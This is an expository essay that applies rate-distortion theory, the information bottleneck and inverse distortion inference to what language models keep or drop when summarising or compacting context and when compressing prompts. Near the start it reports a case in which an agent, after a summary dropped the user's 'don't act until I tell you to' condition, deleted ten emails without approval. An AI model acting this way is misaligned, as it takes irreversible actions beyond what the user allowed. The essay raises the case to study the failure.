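# What Language Models Discard When They Compress Text, and the Distortion Measure This Implies

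## Lossy compression and the measure of what matters

Lossy compression shortens data in a way that prevents exact recovery. JPEG photographs, MP3 recordings and the minutes of a meeting are all lossy, and each depends on some view of which details a user can do without. Information theory expresses this view mathematically as a distortion measure, a function that assigns a penalty to each possible difference between the original and the user's version. Engineers choose this function deliberately when they design an image format, but nobody specifies one when a large language model, a program trained to predict and generate text, summarises a document or shortens the record of its own earlier work.

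*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools, here an email account) had to suggest which messages in an inbox to delete, under the condition "don't act until I tell you to." At first the agent complied. Then a summary replaced the conversation so far, describing the task as deleting promotional and spam emails and omitting the condition. When the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval. A summary can preserve nearly everything in a long conversation and still omit the few words that determine what the agent is allowed to do.

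### Rate and distortion

Claude Shannon set out the mathematics of lossy compression in 1948, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. He began with signals such as speech, which vary continuously and would take infinitely many binary digits to specify exactly. Listeners need only a certain fidelity, so he asked how many digits that fidelity requires.

The *source*, X, is the data before compression, modeled as a random draw from a probability distribution. The *reconstruction*, X̂, is what the user ends up with. The *rate* is how much the compressed version may hold, measured in bits in the theory and often in words or tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes) in practice. The *distortion measure*, d(x, x̂), gives how bad it is to end up with x̂ when the source was x. Shannon compared it to a distance but noted that it need not be symmetric. The asymmetry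 matters for text because losing a "not" from an instruction may do far more harm than gaining one.

One more quantity is necessary. The entropy H(X) is the average uncertainty about X, one bit for a fair coin and zero for a coin with two heads. *Mutual information* is the amount by which the reconstruction reduces that uncertainty:

I(X; X̂) = H(X) − H(X | X̂)

The last term is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who has X̂. If the reconstruction has no connection with the source, the mutual information is zero. If it determines the source completely, the mutual information equals H(X). The *rate-distortion function* is then

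R(D) = min I(X; X̂) subject to E[d(X, X̂)] ≤ D

where E means the average. In words: take every rule, including rules that involve chance, for turning sources into reconstructions. Keep the ones whose average distortion is at most D. Among those, find the rule whose reconstructions carry the least information about the source. It may seem odd to minimise information when the aim is to preserve something. Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, explains the minimum as a price: whatever X̂ reveals about X, the encoder had to send, so mutual information is the cost of the code, while the constraint on D looks after quality. Shannon's theorem makes R(D) a hard boundary. For long enough sequences, codes exist at every rate above it, and no code of any complexity works below it.

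### A fair coin, and a change of measure

Let the source be a fair coin, one bit per toss, and let d be Hamming distortion, which is 0 for a correct bit and 1 for a wrong one. D is then the share of bits that come out wrong. For D between 0 and ½,

R(D) = 1 − H(D), where H(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)

Each toss starts with one bit of uncertainty. Given the reconstruction, the only uncertainty left is whether it is wrong, which has probability D and so amounts to H(D) bits. The code therefore has to supply 1 − H(D) bits per toss.

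At D = 0 the rate is 1 bit per toss, so no bits can be saved. At D = 0.1, H(D) is about 0.469 and the rate falls to about 0.531. A record of a thousand tosses, with a hundred errors allowed, then fits in roughly 531 bits, a saving of nearly half. At D = 0.5 the rate is zero, because a reader who receives nothing can write "heads" a thousand times and be right about half the time.

Codes for short inputs do worse than the limit. Krishnamachari gives a code for two coin tosses that keeps the first bit and drops the second. Its rate is 0.5 bits per toss and its average distortion is 0.25, the lowest possible for two tosses at that rate. Codes for very long sequences can get the distortion down to about 0.11 at the same rate.

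The same small code shows how the choice of which bit to keep can depend on d. Under Hamming distortion, keeping either bit gives 0.25. Suppose instead that the first bit records which of two tasks a user has set, the second records whether the agent must ask before acting, and d assigns 1 to an error in the first and 10 to an error in the second. A code that keeps only the first bit guesses the second wrong half the time, so its average distortion is 5. Keeping only the second bit gives 0.5. Swapping the two error values reverses the ranking, even though the source and the rate stay the same.

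E[d] is an average over everything the source might produce, so a compressor can score well while failing badly on a rare conversation. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, similarly object that the average over all possible images may be irrelevant to the images one actually meets. Some versions of the theory therefore limit how often distortion may exceed D, instead of limiting its average. The theory also requires a probability distribution over the source, and nobody has the true distribution of conversations with an agent. Grünwald and Vitányi quote the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who thought the probabilistic definition of information convincing for a stream of congratulatory telegrams but could not see how to apply it to a novel. For text, R(D) is mostly a way to state the problem precisely, because it can't be computed exactly.

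### Log loss

Someone who reads a summary does not usually try to rebuild the original word for word. The reader comes away with beliefs about what the original contained, some firm and some vague. *Logarithmic loss*, or log loss, is a distortion measure for this situation. The reconstruction is a probability distribution over possible sources, which Courtade and Weissman (2011), in *Multiterminal Source Coding under Logarithmic Loss*, call a "soft" estimate, and the cost is

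d(x, x̂) = log₂(1 / x̂(x))

where x̂(x) is the probability that the estimate gives to the true source. A probability of ½ for the truth costs 1 bit and a probability of ⅛ costs 3. Ruling the truth out altogether costs infinitely much.

Grünwald and Vitányi interpret the average distortion as the number of additional bits the reader would need to determine x. When the reader assigns the correct probabilities given the compressed version, this average is the conditional entropy of the source given that version, and the rate-distortion function is R(D) = H(X) − D. Each additional bit of rate therefore removes one bit of distortion, whichever part of the source it describes.

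Log loss on the whole source weights every bit equally, which is a weakness for text. A bit that settles which of two synonyms the user chose counts as much as a bit that settles whether the user gave permission. Grünwald and Vitányi raise the same problem with a measurement recorded to many digits. The leading digits may carry nearly all the meaning, but a measure that counts missing bits gives the last digits equal weight. Developers train language models with log loss on next-token prediction, but log loss doesn't necessarily govern what a model puts into a summary, because by then the model has been through other kinds of training and is following instructions about what to write.

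### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, objected that rate-distortion theory requires the distortion measure d to be chosen in advance. They argued that d determines which features of the source survive compression, and that often nobody knows which features should. They proposed choosing a second variable, Y, that the compressed version must still predict, and deriving the measure from that choice.

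Their main example is speech. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, so much of the recording can be discarded without losing any words. If Y is the transcript, the code can discard the timbre of the voice except where it helps identify a word. If Y is the speaker's identity, the code has to keep timbre but can discard much of the wording.

With X̃ for the compressed version, the method minimises

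I(X̃; X) − β I(X̃; Y)

The first term is the rate. The second is the information retained about Y, and β sets how much weight that information gets relative to the rate. At β = 0 every source collapses into a single codeword, and as β grows the code keeps finer distinctions. Tishby and colleagues derived the distortion measure from the minimisation rather than assuming it. The distortion from representing x by x̃ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prediction of Y made from x and the one made from x̃. This divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode Y using the second prediction when the first is correct.

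In the inbox case, suppose two equally common kinds of conversation are identical except that one contains the condition "ask first", and a compressor gives both the same summary. If Y is the subject of the task, both conversations lead to the same prediction of Y, so the shared summary loses no information about Y. If Y is whether the agent may delete a message now, and the condition settles that, the summary leaves a reader with even odds where the full conversation gave a definite answer. The summary then loses one bit, which is all the information the conversation held about Y.

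The method is closely related to log loss, but it measures the loss on Y instead of on the source. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) points out that mutual information was originally used because of an intuition about relevance, and that the connection with coding under log loss came later. A person still has to choose Y and know how it depends on X; Tishby and colleagues took that joint distribution as given. For an agent in the middle of a job, Y would have to cover every later step that the history might affect.

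### What the reader already has

A compressor can safely omit anything the reader already knows or can look up. Information theorists call this information *decoder side information*, and the lossy version of the problem is named after Aaron Wyner and Jacob Ziv, who published on it in 1976. In a simple example, a sender has a three-bit string, and the reader has one that differs from it in at most one place. The sender sorts the eight possible strings into four pairs of opposites (000 with 111, 001 with 110, and so on) and sends only the number of the pair, which takes two bits. The reader picks the member of the pair closer to their own string and recovers the message exactly. The sender doesn't need to see the reader's string, only to know that the two differ in at most one place.

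For a language model agent, the side information includes files on disk and web pages that it can open again. An omission therefore does not by itself show that the compressor put a low value on the missing item. If a summary leaves out the contents of a file, the agent may only need to read the file again. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) contrasts a coding agent's files, which it can re-read, with the rules of its task, which are only in the text that the summary replaces and are lost if the summary omits them.

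### Ways of shortening text for a language model

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. As an agent works, it fills the window with user instructions, intermediate reasoning, tool output, failed attempts and partial progress, according to *CompAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for shortening these histories. The survey *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) describes all the available remedies as methods that take everything the model has read and produce a smaller representation that fits a budget. This budget corresponds to the rate in lossy compression.

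Prompt compression deletes or rewrites tokens, or replaces whole passages with a few learned vectors, before the model reads the text. Cache eviction happens while the model runs. For each token it has read, a model stores intermediate results called keys and values to avoid recomputing them. *Practical Online KV Cache Compaction for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how this store grows with every reasoning step and tool response. Eviction methods drop the entries for tokens that the model is predicted not to need, and *Aggron* (2026) lists H2O, StreamingLLM and SnapKV among them. The model can then no longer use those entries, even though the text may still be on the user's screen.

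Summarising produces new text. Replacing an agent's history with a summary so that the agent can keep working is called *context compaction*. *Slipstream* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which the agent pauses, a language model writes the summary, the summary replaces the original context, and the agent resumes. Some systems instead mask old tool outputs, which takes less computation.

Deletion and summarization do different kinds of damage. Deletion leaves only words that were in the original, although removing a "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. A summary can also introduce false statements. *CompAct-Bench* found that compaction distorts the state of a task as well as omitting parts of it. The inbox summary did both, because it dropped the condition and changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

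Compression tasks also differ in how much is known about later use. In query-aware compression, the question is known before anything is discarded, so it supplies the bottleneck's Y. An agent's history, however, has to serve future requests that are not yet known. *Practical Online KV Cache Compaction for LLM Agents* warns that a signal taken only from the current context may represent that later use poorly, and *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites findings that query-aware eviction performs worse when later queries differ from the one it used.

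### The inverse question

In rate-distortion theory, a researcher chooses a distortion measure d and then looks for the best code. The summaries a language model produces are already a code, but the distortion measure that would justify their omissions is unknown.

Shannon described a version of this problem for hearing. He wrote that the ear and brain "determine implicitly" an evaluation of speech and music. He could not write it out as a formula, but he thought that enough experiments could in principle determine it, for instance by counting how often listeners misinterpret a word when one sound replaces another. An investigator can study a compressor similarly by giving it many texts, varying the space allowed, and recording what it keeps and drops. The *implicit distortion measure* is the one under which that behaviour would be optimal. The recorded behaviour provides information about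 this measure because, in an optimal code, substitutions become exponentially rarer as the distortion they cause increases, other things being equal.

What a code keeps and drops may not determine a unique distortion measure. The two-bit code keeps the first bit and drops the second, which shows only that losing the second bit causes no more distortion than losing the first would. The code would be the same whether the two losses caused equal distortion or losing the first caused a thousand times as much.

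## Inferring the measure from what a compressor keeps

Language models are less regular than the two-bit code. Across many similar conversations, a model keeps a given detail in only some of its summaries. The frequency with which it keeps each detail provides more information than a ranking. If the compressor is optimal, a short formula converts these frequencies into distortion values.

Gastpar, Rimoldi and Vetterli (2003), in *To Code, or Not to Code*, used the formula to work out when a signal can cross a noisy channel with no coding at all. They credited it to a 1981 textbook by Imre Csiszár and János Körner, where it appears as an exercise. Let p(x̂ | x) be the probability that a compressor turns source x into reconstruction x̂, and suppose that the reconstructions carry at least some information about the source. The compressor then reaches the rate-distortion function exactly when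 the distortion measure has the form

d(x, x̂) = −c log p(x | x̂) + d₀(x)

Here p(x | x̂) is the probability that the source was x, given that the reconstruction is x̂. The constant c can be any positive number, and d₀ can be any function of the source alone. The first term is large when x̂ rarely stands for x, so an error that an optimal compressor seldom makes must have high distortion.

### Deriving the formula

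An optimal compressor minimises I(X; X̂) + β E[d], where β is the price, in units of information, of one unit of distortion. At the minimum, a small change to any of the probabilities p(x̂ | x) leaves this total unchanged, provided the probabilities for each x still sum to one. The derivative of the mutual information with respect to p(x̂ | x) is p(x) log [p(x̂ | x) / p(x̂)], up to a term that the sum-to-one condition absorbs. The condition for a minimum is therefore that

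log [p(x̂ | x) / p(x̂)] + β d(x, x̂)

depends only on x. Rearranging gives the optimal compressor:

p(x̂ | x) = p(x̂) exp(−β d(x, x̂)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the exponential decline that makes costly substitutions rare.

To run the calculation backwards, take logarithms and solve for d. Bayes' rule allows p(x | x̂) / p(x) to replace p(x̂ | x) / p(x̂), which gives

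d(x, x̂) = −(1/β) log p(x | x̂) + (1/β) [log p(x) − log Z(x)]

The bracketed term depends only on x, so it is part of d₀, and c is 1/β. Mutual information is a convex function of the compressor's probabilities, so any compressor that satisfies the condition is also at a true minimum.

In *To Code, Or Not To Code*, an earlier report of the same work, Gastpar, Rimoldi and Vetterli (2001) checked the formula on a fair bit that a channel flips with probability ε. The formula gives log(1/(1−ε)) for a correct bit and log(1/ε) for a wrong one. Subtracting the first value from both and rescaling gives 0 and 1, which is Hamming distortion.

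With c = 1 and d₀ = 0, the formula is log loss for a reader who knows how the compressor behaves and assigns the correct probabilities to what the original contained. Such a reader can exist for any compressor, which suggests that finding a measure that fits will be easy.

### A task and a rule

Suppose that a conversation sets one of two equally likely tasks and also settles, with even odds, whether the agent must ask before acting. Over many trials the compressed version gives the right task 99% of the time and the right answer about the rule 60% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent. Setting c = 1, using logarithms to base 2 and counting a fully correct version as costing nothing, the formula gives these values:

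| Compressed version | Probability | Inferred cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task and rule both right | 0.594 | 0 |
| Only the rule wrong | 0.396 | 0.58 |
| Only the task wrong | 0.006 | 6.63 |
| Both wrong | 0.004 | 7.21 |

The distortion is log₂(0.99/0.01) = log₂ 99 ≈ 6.63 for a wrong task and log₂(0.60/0.40) = log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.58 for a wrong rule, a ratio of about 11 to 1.

The ratio comes from how the compressor divides its bits between the task and the rule. The compressed version holds 0.92 bits about the task and only 0.03 about the rule. A compressor that treated the two alike could have used the same 0.95 bits to get each right about 88% of the time. The actual split is optimal only if getting the task wrong matters about eleven times as much as getting the rule wrong.

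The errors in that example are symmetric because the compressor turns "ask" into "don't ask" as often as the reverse. Summaries usually omit a rule more often than they invent one. Suppose that half of conversations contain the rule, that the compressor keeps it in 17% of those, and that it never adds the rule to a conversation that lacked it. When a summary omits the rule, the chance that the conversation contained it is 0.83/1.83, or about 45%. When a summary includes the rule, the conversation certainly contained it. The implied distortion is therefore log₂(1.83/0.83) ≈ 1.14 higher for omitting the rule than for keeping it, and infinite for inventing it.

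The infinite value was inferred from a count of zero. If an investigator had tested 300 conversations without the rule and seen no inventions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the distortion for an invention would be only about 3.3. The same caution applies to a code that never makes a certain error. Such a code can reach the rate-distortion function only if that error has infinite distortion. The two-toss code that always kept its first bit met a weaker standard, being the best code for two tosses, and a code can meet that standard with finite distortions.

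The inferred penalty for omission also depends on how common the rule is. If only one conversation in ten contained the rule and the compressor still kept it 17% of the time, the penalty would rise from 1.14 to about 3.6. Rare facts take more bits to report, so a compressor that reports them as often as common ones must give them more weight. A benchmark that puts a rule in every test conversation doesn't show how common the rule is in real use.

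The calculation also assumes that the reader knows this compressor well enough to arrive at the 45% when the summary contains no rule. An agent that treats a missing rule as permission may do far more harm than one would infer from the 1.14.

### What the frequencies leave open

The scale of the distortion values is arbitrary. Multiplying every value by a thousand and dividing β by a thousand leaves the compressor's behaviour unchanged. The ratio of 11 to 1 is therefore meaningful, but the figure 6.63 alone is not. Observers can't infer from the compressor's behaviour whether the measure rates errors as grave or trivial overall.

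The function d₀ also cannot be inferred from the data, because it represents distortion that depends only on the source and not on the summary. A conversation about deleting patient records may be more dangerous than one about sorting holiday photographs, but if the danger is the same under every summary, it has no effect on which summary is best. The data determine only how much worse one reconstruction is than another *for the same source*, up to the common scale.

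The measure is even harder to infer for reconstructions that the compressor never produces. For these, the optimality conditions that *Indirect Rate-Distortion Function of a Binary i.i.d Source* (Kipnis, Rini and Goldsmith, 2015) takes from Robert Gallager give an inequality instead of an equation. An unused summary must have high enough distortion that it isn't worth using, but its exact distortion could be anything above that threshold. A compressor that conveys nothing about the source has zero mutual information under any measure, so the formula does not apply to it.

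A more serious limit is that any code is optimal for some suitably chosen measure. Gastpar and colleagues reached this conclusion by extending the formula to codes of any finite length, treating a whole block as a single symbol. Observing a compressor at a single rate can therefore never refute the claim that it is optimal, because even a bad compressor is optimal under some peculiar measure.

Suppose a fault makes a compressor cut off the last part of every conversation. If users tend to state their rules at the end, the formula assigns low distortion to errors in rules, although the fault has nothing to do with rules. If a compressor instead garbles the rule so often that it is right only 40% of the time, log₂(0.40/0.60) is about −0.58, and the inferred measure assigns more distortion to the correct rule than to the wrong one. Gastpar and colleagues met a milder version of the problem.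 They computed the measure for a signal with a Laplace distribution (sharply peaked, with long tails) sent through noise of the same type, and obtained a workable but complicated function. They wrote that whether it was "practically meaningful" had no straightforward answer and depended on the physical objectives.

Testing for optimality requires several rates. If the compressor has a fixed measure, changing the budget changes only β in the measure, so all the logarithms in the example must grow or shrink by the same factor. If a smaller budget reduces accuracy on the rule from 60% to 55%, then at the 11-to-1 ratio, accuracy on the task should fall from 99% to about 91%. If a larger budget raises accuracy on the rule to 80%, errors about the task should fall to about one in 6.7 million. If accuracy on the task instead rises only to 99.9%, the ratio has fallen to about 5 to 1, and no single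 measure of this kind explains both budgets.

Economists reached a similar requirement through models of *rational inattention*, in which a person chooses what to learn before making a decision, and learning has a cost. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) restates a theorem by Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean that gives the conditions under which someone's choices across a set of decision problems, with known payoffs, are consistent with some cost of information. When the payoffs are also unknown, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses observations of an agent in two or more environments to recover a set of possible payoffs and information costs, not a unique pair. The rate-distortion formula avoids some of this ambiguity only by assuming that the cost of information is mutual information.

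That assumption is doubtful for summaries, because instructions to summarise usually limit the number of words. Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, define the rate of a statement as the number of words needed to express it, and distortion as the number of questions that a summary fails to answer. If all questions count equally, the ideal summary for answering k of them consists of the k shortest statements. A rule with three exceptions takes many words to state, so it would be among the first statements omitted. Anyone applying the inverse formula, which counts information rather than words, would wrongly infer from this omission that the summariser gives the rule little weight.

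### Values and beliefs about later use

Even when a compressor behaves perfectly consistently, what it keeps depends on both its distortion measure and its predictions about later events. It has access only to the conversation, but the harm from omitting a rule depends on whether the agent later reaches a step where the rule applies. Information theorists call this kind of problem *indirect source coding*. The encoder observes Y, which is only evidence about the variable X that matters to the user.

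The problem reduces to ordinary compression of Y under an amended measure, which Kipnis and colleagues write as

d̂(y, x̂) = E[d(X, x̂) | Y = y]

The amended cost d̂ is the average of the true cost d over the possible values of X, given the evidence. Applying the inverse formula to a compressor's behaviour recovers d̂, up to scale and offset, rather than d.

In the example with the 11-to-1 ratio, suppose the agent is certain to need the task but the compressor's behaviour reflects a 5% chance that the rule will apply. The expected harm from losing the rule is then 5% of the harm done when the rule applies and is missing. To produce the observed ratio, that harm must be about 1.8 times the harm of losing the task. So the compressor could weight a broken rule more heavily than a lost task and still drop the rule most of the time, because it assigns a low probability to the rule applying. A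 compressor that assigned a probability of 100%, and weighted a broken rule one-eleventh as heavily as a lost task, would behave identically.

Varying the evidence can help separate a compressor's beliefs about whether a rule will be used from the harm it assigns to breaking the rule. An investigator could put the same rule in two conversations, announce in only one that deletions come next, and compare how often the rule survives compression. If the announcement doesn't change the harm assigned to a wrongful deletion, any difference in survival must come from beliefs about use. That harm is hard to hold constant, because the announcement may also lead a compressor to treat deletions as important.

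Kipnis and colleagues worked out the case where X is a binary variable and Y is a copy of it with some bits flipped. For a fair bit flipped with probability p, the amended distortion is p when the reconstruction agrees with Y and 1 − p when it disagrees. The difference, 1 − 2p, shrinks as Y becomes less reliable. After normalising, the inferred measure is Hamming distortion for every p below ½, so we can't tell from it how reliable Y is, even though this has a large effect on users. To get 80% of the bits right, a code needs 0.28 bits per symbol when it can observe X directly and 0.46 when it observes only Y with p = 0.1. At that p, no code can get more than 90% right, however many bits it uses.

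### A code judged by another measure

An inferred measure becomes useful when someone compares it with what a user wants. The compressor described earlier gets the task right 99% of the time and the rule 60%. For a user who assigns a loss of 10 to a wrong rule and 1 to a wrong task, as in the two-bit example, its average loss is 0.01 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.01. A compressor with the two accuracies exchanged uses the same rate and has an average loss of 0.4 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.5, so the wrong measure makes the loss about eight times as large.

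Niesen, Shah and Wornell (2008), in *Source Coding with Mismatched Distortion Measures*, asked what a user can guarantee about a code without inspecting it. Suppose the code has rate R and average distortion at most D under a measure ρ, but the user cares about another measure, ρ̃. The guarantee is the largest average of ρ̃ over all joint distributions of source and reconstruction that satisfy both limits. No such code can do worse, and some long codes come arbitrarily close to this bound. In this setting, both the encoder and the decoder are designed for ρ. Much earlier work let the decoder adapt to ρ̃. A reader adapts in a similar way when they know that a rule's omission from a compressed text is only weak evidence that the original had no such rule.

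A conference version by Niesen, Shah and Wornell works through a source made of two independent Gaussian numbers. The code's measure weights squared errors in the two numbers equally, while the user's weights are a and b, with a at least as large as b. An optimal code with distortion D under the equal-weight measure gives the user a loss of (a + b)D/2. If the code uses more rate than it needs, the worst-case loss can rise towards aD, because its errors can then be concentrated in the number the user weights more heavily. With a = 2 and b = 0.5, the loss can rise from 1.25D to as much as 2D. A code that is efficient under the wrong measure therefore gives the user some protection, because its errors can't be distributed arbitrarily.

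For other pairs of measures, no guarantee exists. If the code's measure is squared error and the user's is the fourth power of the error, the worst case is infinite at every rate above the minimum because of rare, enormous errors. An error of size 100 that occurs once in 10,000 times adds only 1 to the average squared error but 10,000 to the average fourth power.

Kipnis, Rini and Goldsmith (2016), in *Compress-and-Estimate and the Shannon Risk*, studied how well a quantity can be estimated from data that a good lossy code compressed without regard to that quantity. They found conditions under which the rate-distortion optimum for the data correctly predicts the estimation error. The prediction depends on knowing the distortion measure for which the code was good, and we don't know that measure for a language model's summary.

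### Costs inferred from human and machine errors

Psychologists have tried this kind of inference on people. In *The cost of misremembering* (2015), Chris Sims set out to infer the loss function of visual working memory, which has limited capacity. In *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception* (2018), he applied rate-distortion theory to published experiments in which people had to identify one stimulus from a set. The stimuli included tastes, colours, musical timbres, spoken consonants and vibrations on the skin. For each experiment, he used the confusion matrix, a table of how often people gave each response to each stimulus, to estimate the loss function that would make those confusions optimal.

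Sims wanted to explain why the tendency to confuse two stimuli falls exponentially with their psychological distance, a pattern the psychologist Roger Shepard had called a universal law. Shepard measured confusion by multiplying the two error frequencies for a pair, dividing by the product of the two frequencies of correct responses, and taking the square root. When these frequencies come from the optimal-compressor equation, p(x̂) and Z(x) cancel. If costs are symmetric and zero for correct responses, only exp(−β d) is left, so the law holds with cost in place of distance.

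The fits were close, with typical errors of about 0.01, but they are weaker evidence than they seem because an unrestricted table of costs can reproduce any single confusion matrix, and the exponential curve then follows by algebra. *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception* (Frank, 2018) also derives the exponential pattern from a few invariances that any perceptual scale must satisfy, without assuming efficient coding.

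Tests in which something changed between conditions are more persuasive. In one experiment, a case of the several-rates test, listeners identified consonants at six levels of background noise. Sims assumed that noise reduced the rate but didn't change the distortion assigned to each confusion, and predicted how steeply the exponential would fall at each level without fitting further parameters. The observed slopes followed the predictions closely.

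Another experiment varied the penalties for error. Participants judged the loudness of tones and earned points that they could exchange for money. When all errors carried equal penalties, the inferred loss function was symmetric. When overestimates lost more points than underestimates, it became asymmetric, and a model with an asymmetric loss function fit the data better than a symmetric one. The method thus recovered the direction of an asymmetry that was known in advance. Sims also ran an identification "experiment" on the JPEG image format, counting how often the algorithm substituted one pixel value for another. Substitutions became exponentially rarer as error increased, with error measured by JPEG's own frequency weighting.

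*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) extended the method to neural networks that classify images. It compared the networks with people on the same 16 categories, under twelve kinds of image distortion such as noise, rotation and loss of contrast. People's one-way confusions were weak and spread over many pairs of categories, while the networks' were strong and concentrated, with many kinds of image misclassified into the same few categories.

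They also simulated systems whose true distortion measure they knew and tried to recover it from the errors. Of 1,800 runs, 138 broke down numerically. Among the rest, 31% failed a lenient check, which required a correlation above only 0.2 between the symmetric parts of the recovered and true measures. Recovery was worse when errors were concentrated on a few answers. In the condition with the widest gap, the method succeeded in 87% of runs with diffuse errors and 45% with concentrated ones. More data did not reliably help when errors were concentrated. Omission from summaries resembles concentrated error, since many different conversations end up with the same summary that leaves out the rule.

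The data alone do not determine the complete table of costs, so prior assumptions supply part of what is missing. *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026), which also fits costs to the errors of biological and artificial vision, constrains the symmetric, asymmetric and diagonal parts of the table separately. Caglar and colleagues note that they did not directly test how sensitive their results on real data were to the choice of prior.

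### Language models

No published study appears to have fitted a distortion measure in this way to the summaries or compressed contexts of a current language model. The nearest work concerns classification. In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024) treated language models as rationally inattentive decision-makers and estimated utilities from the models' choices, for instance when an off-the-shelf model labelled text as hate speech. They report that the choices were consistent with maximizing some utility net of some cost of attention. Because many utilities can fit the same choices, their algorithms select one, such as the sparsest. These estimates concern labels, not which facts a model keeps or drops in a summary. Gong and colleagues study language models' summaries at several lengths, but they choose the distortion measure themselves and score the models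 against it.

Fitting the distortion measure to summaries would require constructed conversations, so that the frequency of each rule and task was known. It would also require many summaries of each conversation at several length limits, and a fixed reader to turn each summary into a definite answer about what the conversation contained. Experiments that vary only the length limit show the order in which details disappear, but without known base rates and error counts in both directions, they can't show how heavily the measure weights each kind of error.

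## Deleting tokens from prompts and caches

Nobody can calculate the best possible summary of a long conversation because there are too many candidates to compare, but comparing them all is possible for very short prompts. In *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression*, Nagle, Girish and colleagues (2024) tried every shortened version of each prompt in a small test set to measure how far the compression methods of the time fell short of the optimum.

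### The optimum as a linear program

In their model, a compressor replaces a prompt X with a shorter prompt M, and a fixed language model reads M and answers a question Q about X. The correct answer is Y. The rate is the average of len(M)/len(X), the share of tokens kept. Distortion depends only on the answer, so M may look nothing like X. It is measured either by 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, or by log loss on Y.

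In Shannon's theory, an engineer can design the decoder as well as the code. Here the decoder is the language model, so a compressed prompt's value depends on how that particular model responds to it.

Let P(m | x) be the probability that the compressor turns prompt x into m. The average rate and the average distortion are both weighted sums of these probabilities, so finding the lowest distortion at a given rate is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Mutual information is not linear in these probabilities, so the simplification comes from counting tokens instead of bits. The program is still too large to solve directly. Nagle and colleagues solved an equivalent problem, its dual:

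D\*(R) = max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λR + Σₓ minₘ [D(x, m) + λR(x, m)] }

D(x, m) and R(x, m) are the distortion and rate of replacing x with m, each multiplied by the probability of x. λ is the weight on length. For a given λ, the best m for each prompt doesn't depend on the other prompts.

Suppose two equally common prompts have ten tokens each, and each can shrink to six tokens or to two. Prompt A leads to no wrong answers at six tokens and 10% at two. Prompt B leads to 10% wrong answers at six tokens and 50% at two. Keeping the four extra tokens reduces errors by an average of 2.5 percentage points per token for A and 10 for B. If we keep them only where they reduce errors by at least 5 points per token, A should shrink to two tokens and B to six. This keeps 8 of the 20 tokens, a rate of 0.4, with an average error of 10%. Keeping six tokens of A and two of B gives the same rate but an average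 error of 25%.

A distortion measure is harder to infer from this kind of optimal compressor than from the kind in Shannon's theory. For a given penalty per token, this compressor always picks the same version of a prompt unless several versions tie. The inverse formula does not apply, because it requires the probability of a substitution to fall exponentially as its distortion rises. In the example, an observer who knew the penalty would learn only that the extra tokens are worth less than 5 points each for A and more than 5 for B.

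### Binary strings and the value of knowing the question

Calculating D(x, m) means running the language model on every candidate m. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, even a three-token prompt has about a billion possible shorter prompts. Nagle and colleagues therefore used strings of four to ten 0s and 1s, in which each digit matched the previous one with probability 0.9. They asked seven questions about the strings, with 200 test examples each: how many 1s the string has, how many 0s, its parity, its longest run, whether it is a palindrome, how often it switches between 0 and 1, and what digit comes next. Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on such examples, answered the questions.

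Most existing methods were far from the optimum, and how far depended on the question. Several delete the tokens to which a language model assigns the highest probability. In these strings a repeated digit carries log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits and a changed digit log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 3.3 bits, so such a method deletes repeats first. It could shorten 1100111100 to 1010, which has the same three switches but only two 1s instead of six. These methods did well when the question was how many switches a string had, even without access to the question, because the predictable digits were irrelevant to that count.

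Nagle and colleagues also built two methods that use the question. QuerySelect keeps a fixed share of the tokens, while Adaptive QuerySelect keeps more tokens from some prompts than from others, as the optimal compressor did with A and B. Adaptive QuerySelect was the only method tested that beat the best possible compressor that does not use the question.

At some rates, the model answered better from the optimal compressed prompts than from the full prompts. Calculating the optimum requires the correct answers and the model's response to every candidate, so it can favor strings that happen to make this model answer correctly. The practical compressors had no access to the answering model. Part of the gap between them and the optimum may therefore reflect information that no deployed compressor would have, rather than a poor choice of tokens.

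A second test used ten English sentences of at most about 15 tokens, with four questions each. Candidates were limited to deletions, which left 2ⁿ for a prompt of n tokens. The best candidate gave much lower distortion than the full prompt, with about 70% fewer tokens when the compressor knew the question and about 40% fewer when it did not. Distortion was measured by two automatic scores of how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, so these limits are optimal only with respect to those scores. Nagle and colleagues call choosing a measure that matches human judgements of meaning a crucial open problem.

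For the binary strings, allowing every shorter string gave almost the same optimum as allowing only deletions. This doesn't seem to hold for ordinary text, which offers synonyms and shorter phrasings. *Cmprsr* (2025) compared 25 language models as compressors, then trained one to paraphrase without seeing the question. That model outperformed token deletion at every compression rate tested, on meeting transcripts, long documents and short mathematics problems. Deletion can also create ambiguity. For example, the fragment "February April" may have been a range or two separate dates.

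### Surprisal

Li, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing Context to Enhance Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models*, introduced Selective Context, one of the methods in the binary-string test. It scores each token by its *surprisal*:

I(xᵢ) = −log₂ P(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁)

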